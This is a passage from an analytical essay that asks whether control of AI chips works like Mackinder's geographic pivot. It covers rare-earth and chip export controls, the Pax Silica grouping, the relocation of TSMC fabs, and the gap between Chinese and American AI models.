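Farrell and Newman argued against an older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence in such networks usually runs both ways and that lopsided networks even out as new hubs appear. Evidence from the chip industry partly supports each side. Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a state controls a chokepoint only if it has a near monopoly. By his figures Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, which meets that test,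 but so does China's share of the world's rare earth refining, at roughly 90 per cent.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of them. In October it added five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. The new rules specifically required case-by-case review for advanced chipmaking.

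After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On 9 November 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. The pause never covered the licences of April 2025. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need one for each sale of dysprosium or terbium, which the best magnets require.

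China has done the same with gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. It banned their export to the United States in 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, though sales to the American military remain forbidden.

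These short extensions let China maintain the threat while giving up little. They also show that neither side can act freely, because each has held back controls it had already announced. Mackinder's theory has no real equivalent for this, since Britain did not depend on the Russian steppe for battleship parts.

Dysprosium and terbium come mostly from clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar, not from Bayan Obo, the rare-earth mine on the inland steppe that a defender of the Heartland might cite. China's hold on these two metals depends on its refineries at least as much as on its mines, and other countries could build refineries, given enough money and time.

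### Pax Silica

The United States has responded by organising its suppliers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that want to make AI supply chains less vulnerable, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, records its growth from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined that June. Taiwan, which makes the chips, took part in the June summit but did not sign as a formal member (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

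The grouping is much looser than its imperial name suggests. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the founding declaration as non-binding. On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five working groups on topics such as supply chains and technology security. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of a planned $250 million US fund Congress had approved or the State Department had spent.

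One of its projects would give the United States something like Farrell and Newman's panopticon. The State Department has proposed up to $50 million for a system that would start in Panama and combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to identify suspicious shipments. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed contractor and no sign that work had begun.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), by two journalists at the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle". The complaint has some force, but a state that held the decisive position alone wouldn't need partners. The United States has to persuade two dozen governments, and some of them want to keep their options open. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which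 China set up in Shanghai. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) describes a draft American letter, reported by Reuters in August, warning that membership of rival initiatives might be incompatible with Pax Silica. The State Department had not publicly adopted that position.

### Data centres in the interior

Kazakhstan is also the member of Pax Silica that lies squarely in Mackinder's pivot area, and it offers mostly raw material. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. It does not make advanced chips. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* lists data centres, mineral processing and high-tech factories among the things the country hopes to develop.

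China has gone further, with Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cheap power and empty land are good reasons to put computers in the interior, and a navy would find them hard to reach. But the owner has to keep replacing the chips, and an inland location helps little if the next generation has to come from a fab on the coast.

### Fabs outside Taiwan

The fabs have begun to spread. TSMC announced a site in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. In March 2025 it raised its planned American investment to 165 billion dollars, enough for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. A month later its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of the company's capacity for its most advanced chips, the 2-nanometre generation and beyond. TSMC also has a fab in Japan and is building one in Germany, both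 planned mainly for older kinds of chip.

If TSMC carries out the Arizona plan, keeps the rest of that capacity in Taiwan and still makes 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, Taiwan's share of the world total would be 0.9 × 0.7, or about 63 per cent. That is a large drop, but Taiwan would still be the main source. The Taiwanese government also requires TSMC's foreign fabs to stay at least a generation behind those at home, and in 2025 AI chips made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The chokepoint is moving, but too slowly to make much difference in a crisis in the next few years.

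Chip production can move, which matters a great deal for the analogy. Mackinder emphasized geography because he thought geographical quantities were "more nearly constant than the human". He doubted that even a social revolution would change Russia's relation to the limits of its territory. TSMC has existed only since 1987, and subsidies, tariffs and customers' worries were enough to start moving its most advanced work across the Pacific. Skilled workers and dense networks of suppliers make a fab hard to copy, but they are human quantities in Mackinder's sense.

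### An "oceanic frontage"

One argument for giving Taiwan's location a more lasting importance starts from the last paragraph of Mackinder's lecture. He imagined that the Chinese, "organized by the Japanese", might overthrow the Russian Empire and take its territory. Using a racist catchphrase of the time, he called this a possible "yellow peril to the world's freedom", because such a power would add "an oceanic frontage to the resources of the great continent", which Russia had never managed to do.

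The American writer Robert Kaplan opened a 2010 *Foreign Affairs* essay with this passage and applied it to modern China, without the racial language. China already has a long coast, but Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines form a line of islands between it and the open Pacific. Kaplan argued that if China gained Taiwan, its navy would be much freer to operate beyond that line, which on this reading makes Taiwan the chokepoint for China's access to the ocean.

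The comparison is imperfect, because Russia still holds most of the old pivot area, and friendly relations with Russia are different from control of its territory. But the naval argument is serious. General Douglas MacArthur compared Taiwan to an unsinkable aircraft carrier in 1950, 37 years before TSMC was founded, and the island would keep its naval importance if every fab moved to Arizona. The argument is therefore no evidence that chips are the new pivot.

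## Whether control of chips brings lasting power

If the second link of the chain is right and compute decides who leads in AI, a country that cannot get enough chips should fall behind. Since October 2022 the United States has been trying to make China fall behind by limiting its access to chips.

### American export controls since 2022

Under US rules introduced in October 2022, companies needed a licence to sell China the best AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse it. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says one aim was to "strangle the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries".

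The rules used performance thresholds, and Nvidia soon had chips for China that fell just below them. Its H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults the government for relying so heavily on that connection speed and for underestimating what a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 a new Huawei phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The controls were supposed to hold Chinese fabs at the much less advanced level of 14 or 16 nanometres.

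In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the thresholds enough to cover the H800. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), the department aimed to deny China leading-edge chips without constraining American companies too much. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates slowly but has enough fast memory to run trained models well. In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies and other bodies to its trade blacklist. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that some of them were Japanese, South Korean or Singaporean.

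The Trump administration has been less consistent. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials promptly told those developers not to buy the chip.

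In January 2026 the department went further and agreed to consider licences for H200-class chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could send China no more than half the volume they sold at home. By mid-May no Nvidia chips had arrived, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponisation of Supply Chains*, partly because China was favouring its own manufacturers.

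All this time, a Chinese company could legally rent the best chips in Malaysia, for example. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this on 12 January 2026, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes as an attempt to close the "cloud loophole". The administration eventually acted by regulation instead, with a rule in force since 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold works out at about 760 H100s, a tiny number for a leading AI developer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also restricts chip sales to Indonesia,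 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips might be diverted from there.

So in December 2026 a Chinese firm can buy certain chips with a licence, and it also needs a licence to rent those chips in quantity abroad. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) confirms that the department has postponed its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms until the day in January 2027 when China's rare-earth pause ends.

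### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have reached the same level seven months later on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

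Other measures suggest a smaller gap. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, by Epoch AI's count. Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference in benchmark scores at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent by October. These percentages are hard to interpret, since the last few points on a benchmark often come from the hardest problems. The trend also may not last. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could grow to nine months.

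How the Chinese model Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends on the test. When Moonshot announced it in July 2026, it came third in a widely used general ranking, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). That month CAISI and its British counterpart tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It was also given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not use any of them to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for about 20.

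These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. If American companies keep their strongest models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider.

### Slowed, or kept behind?

The claim that the controls slowed China is easily confused with the claim that they kept it behind. The first means that Chinese models are worse than they would have been if Chinese firms had been able to buy freely. The second means that China would have caught up without the controls.

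There is strong evidence that chip controls slow China. The United States has about seven times China's installed compute, and Huawei cannot make up the difference. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than any lack of money.

The second claim is much harder to establish. Chinese models were already behind before October 2022, and their lag has since grown and shrunk without a clear trend. The Chinese government has also turned away American chips that its companies were allowed to buy, so some of the shortage is its own choice.

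The lag is also shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. World compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a sevenfold difference is worth about 20 months of growth (ln 7 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.6 years). If models were only as good as a country's stock of chips allowed, China would be 20 months behind, but it is four to eight months behind. Part of this discrepancy doesn't weaken the second link, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and a new model depends on the compute its developer can spare, but the rest still needs an explanation.

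Smuggled chips don't explain it, because the sevenfold figure already includes them. Chips rented abroad are a more likely explanation, since statistics count them in the country where they are located. Nobody has published a good count of these rented chips. If they mattered a great deal, the effects of the November 2026 rule should begin to show in Chinese models during 2027.

Gains in efficiency could also weaken the power that comes from controlling chips. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 in late 2024 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, thanks to better algorithms and better Nvidia chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the American think tank IAPS, argues that this did not make compute less important, because developers with more chips use the same savings to train larger models and serve more people. It also disputes the argument that scarcity helps Chinese firms by making them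 inventive. IAPS replies that if this were so, companies would be selling off their chips. This is a good reply to the claim that having fewer chips is better overall, but it leaves open whether the shortage pushed Chinese firms to find savings they would otherwise have missed.

Distillation is the explanation for the narrowing gap that worries American officials most. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one American official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what China could do with its own chips, talent and data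 from what it derives from the United States, and they single out distillation as important and fixable. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A country that relied mostly on distillation would slow down too, since it can't copy a model that nobody has built. So distillation makes it hard for the leader to get far ahead but does little to help the follower overtake.

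DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The US chip ban was loose for its first year and tighter after that, so it could have slowed China without keeping the gap from closing. Phenomenal World leaves out this possibility when it argues that DeepSeek's success puts supporters of the controls in a dilemma, because either the ban worked and Chinese firms don't need American chips, or DeepSeek got the chips anyway and the ban failed.

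### Why a lead in chips decays

Without new chips, a share *s* of the world's compute falls to *s* ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years if the world total grows by a factor *g* each year. Siberia's share of Eurasia's land, by contrast, is the same as it was in 1904.

Suppose the state starts with half the world's compute and its own stock stays fixed. If the world total grows 3.3-fold a year, as Stanford HAI estimates, the state's share falls to about 15 per cent after one year and under 5 per cent after two, halving every seven months. Even if the total only doubled each year, the share would fall to 25 per cent after one year and 12.5 per cent after two.

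If Taiwan's fabs stop and everyone is cut off at once, countries' shares of the world's compute stay roughly the same, which favours whoever already has the most. On recent figures, about 70 per cent of the world's compute is less than a year old and Nvidia supplies about 60 per cent of it, so Nvidia's yearly output is around 40 per cent of the world's stock. Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia, or under 2 per cent of the stock. China now has about 10 per cent of the stock. Even if it doubled its output every year, it would need more than five years to match what the United States already has, without counting any chips from Arizona.

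A lead in chips is therefore secure only as long as the supply of chips is. To keep its lead, the United States needs its controls to work every year against buyers with strong reasons to evade them. Mackinder's Heartland was shielded from sea power partly by rivers that drain into the Arctic, a barrier that needed no enforcement.

### Leading in a technology and using it

A country with a secure lead in AI would still have to turn it into power, much as Mackinder's pivot state would first have had to build fleets. The Cold War offers some evidence that this can be done. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, argues that American denial of chip technology crippled the Soviet Union's precision weapons and its economy, "costing it the Cold War". The effect on weapons was real, but the Soviet economy had so many other troubles that the conclusion seems much too strong.

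Kumar's other example is Japan, whose chip industry declined after American trade pressure in the 1980s. Japanese firms had about half the world market by the end of that decade, but even then Japan was not the leading economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses Japan to make a more general argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, raises productivity mainly when many industries reorganise their work around it, which takes decades. Ding argues that the country that adopts the technology most widely gains more than the one that invents it or dominates the newest industry.

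He also cites two earlier cases. He attributes Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution more to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, helped by a large supply of mechanics who could adapt it, than to the cotton industry, the usual explanation. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the largest industrial power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the Japanese case, the United States trained far more software engineers than Japan and used computers in more of its economy.

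The leader in the most glamorous industry lost out in two of the three cases. This is a serious problem for the third link, even though three cases are few and the countries also differed in other ways.

Chinese open-weight models seem to fit Ding's argument well. CAISI found that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. In November 2026, The Record reported, the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting such models because they are cheap and easy to customise. It is not obvious that China benefits most from this, because on Ding's theory the benefit goes to the economy that uses the technology. An American company running a Chinese model therefore adds to American productivity. China may gain influence over developers' habits, but it cannot withdraw a model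 that people have already downloaded. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

Using AI widely also requires chips. A country with seven times the compute can run very roughly seven times as many copies of an equally good model. So if Ding is right, being first matters less, but having compute still matters nearly as much.

### If AI speeds up AI research

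Ding's cases all involve technologies that could not improve themselves. Chemists had to invent better dyes, and engineers had to design better machine tools. If AI systems can do AI research, a lead of a few months could matter far more than any lead in chemistry did.

Suppose the leading country is seven months ahead when its AI systems begin to triple the pace of its research. By the time the follower has systems that good, the leader has done work that would have taken 21 months at the old pace. The follower is still seven months behind, but the difference between the two countries' systems is three times as large. A follower with a seventh of the chips can also run fewer AI researchers and experiments, so its research speeds up less and it falls more than seven months behind. The leader does not have to stay ahead for decades if it can do something decisive in those months, such as finding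 a defence against its rival's missiles.

This could happen soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that its Claude model made over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. A month earlier, the company had estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant to the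 argument, because more code is not the same as faster research.

A lead in chips can become decisive in this way only if compute is so scarce that a rival cannot make up for the shortage with ingenuity. But if it is so scarce that experiments are already waiting for chips, a million extra AI researchers will mostly have to wait too, and research will speed up less than one would expect from their number.

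Control of chips also brings lasting power only if results leak slowly. So far they seem to have leaked quickly, since a sevenfold difference in compute has come with a lag of only four to eight months. A company could slow the leak by using its best models only internally, because rivals cannot distil answers they never see. Spies could still steal the models, and researchers could take ideas with them when they change jobs.

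Rivals must also be unable to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to try sabotage, and a state that believed it had only months left would have a strong reason to. China could also restrict rare earth exports or attack Taiwan, though by the arithmetic above, stopping the fabs would probably preserve the American lead in compute for some time. These conditions are demanding, but none is far-fetched, and on the forecast timelines there would be little time for the slow diffusion that Ding describes.

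### Companies and governments

The chain is about states, but private companies own most of the chips and nearly all the leading models. The Russian state built the Trans-Siberian railway and commanded the army that travelled on it. The American government, by contrast, can forbid Nvidia to sell a chip to China, but it does not decide what Microsoft or Google trains on the chips they own.

The companies also influence the rules. Huang prevailed on the H20 against the advice of former officials from Trump's first administration, who called the decision "a strategic misstep". Phenomenal World attributes the change to a split between security officials, who want to contain China, and technology companies, which want to sell there. This is plausible for Nvidia, but American AI developers have a different interest, since they compete with Chinese developers for customers and chips.

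Governments can still act quickly. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule, which suggests that Washington also treats compute as a matter of high policy. These powers let a government stop a company from selling or releasing something, but they are much less useful for telling it what to build. To turn a lead in AI into military strength, a state would need the company's engineers to cooperate or would have to take over the work.

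Beijing has a firmer hold on its companies, as it showed when it told them to do without the H20, a chip many of them wanted. But those companies own only a small part of the world's AI compute.
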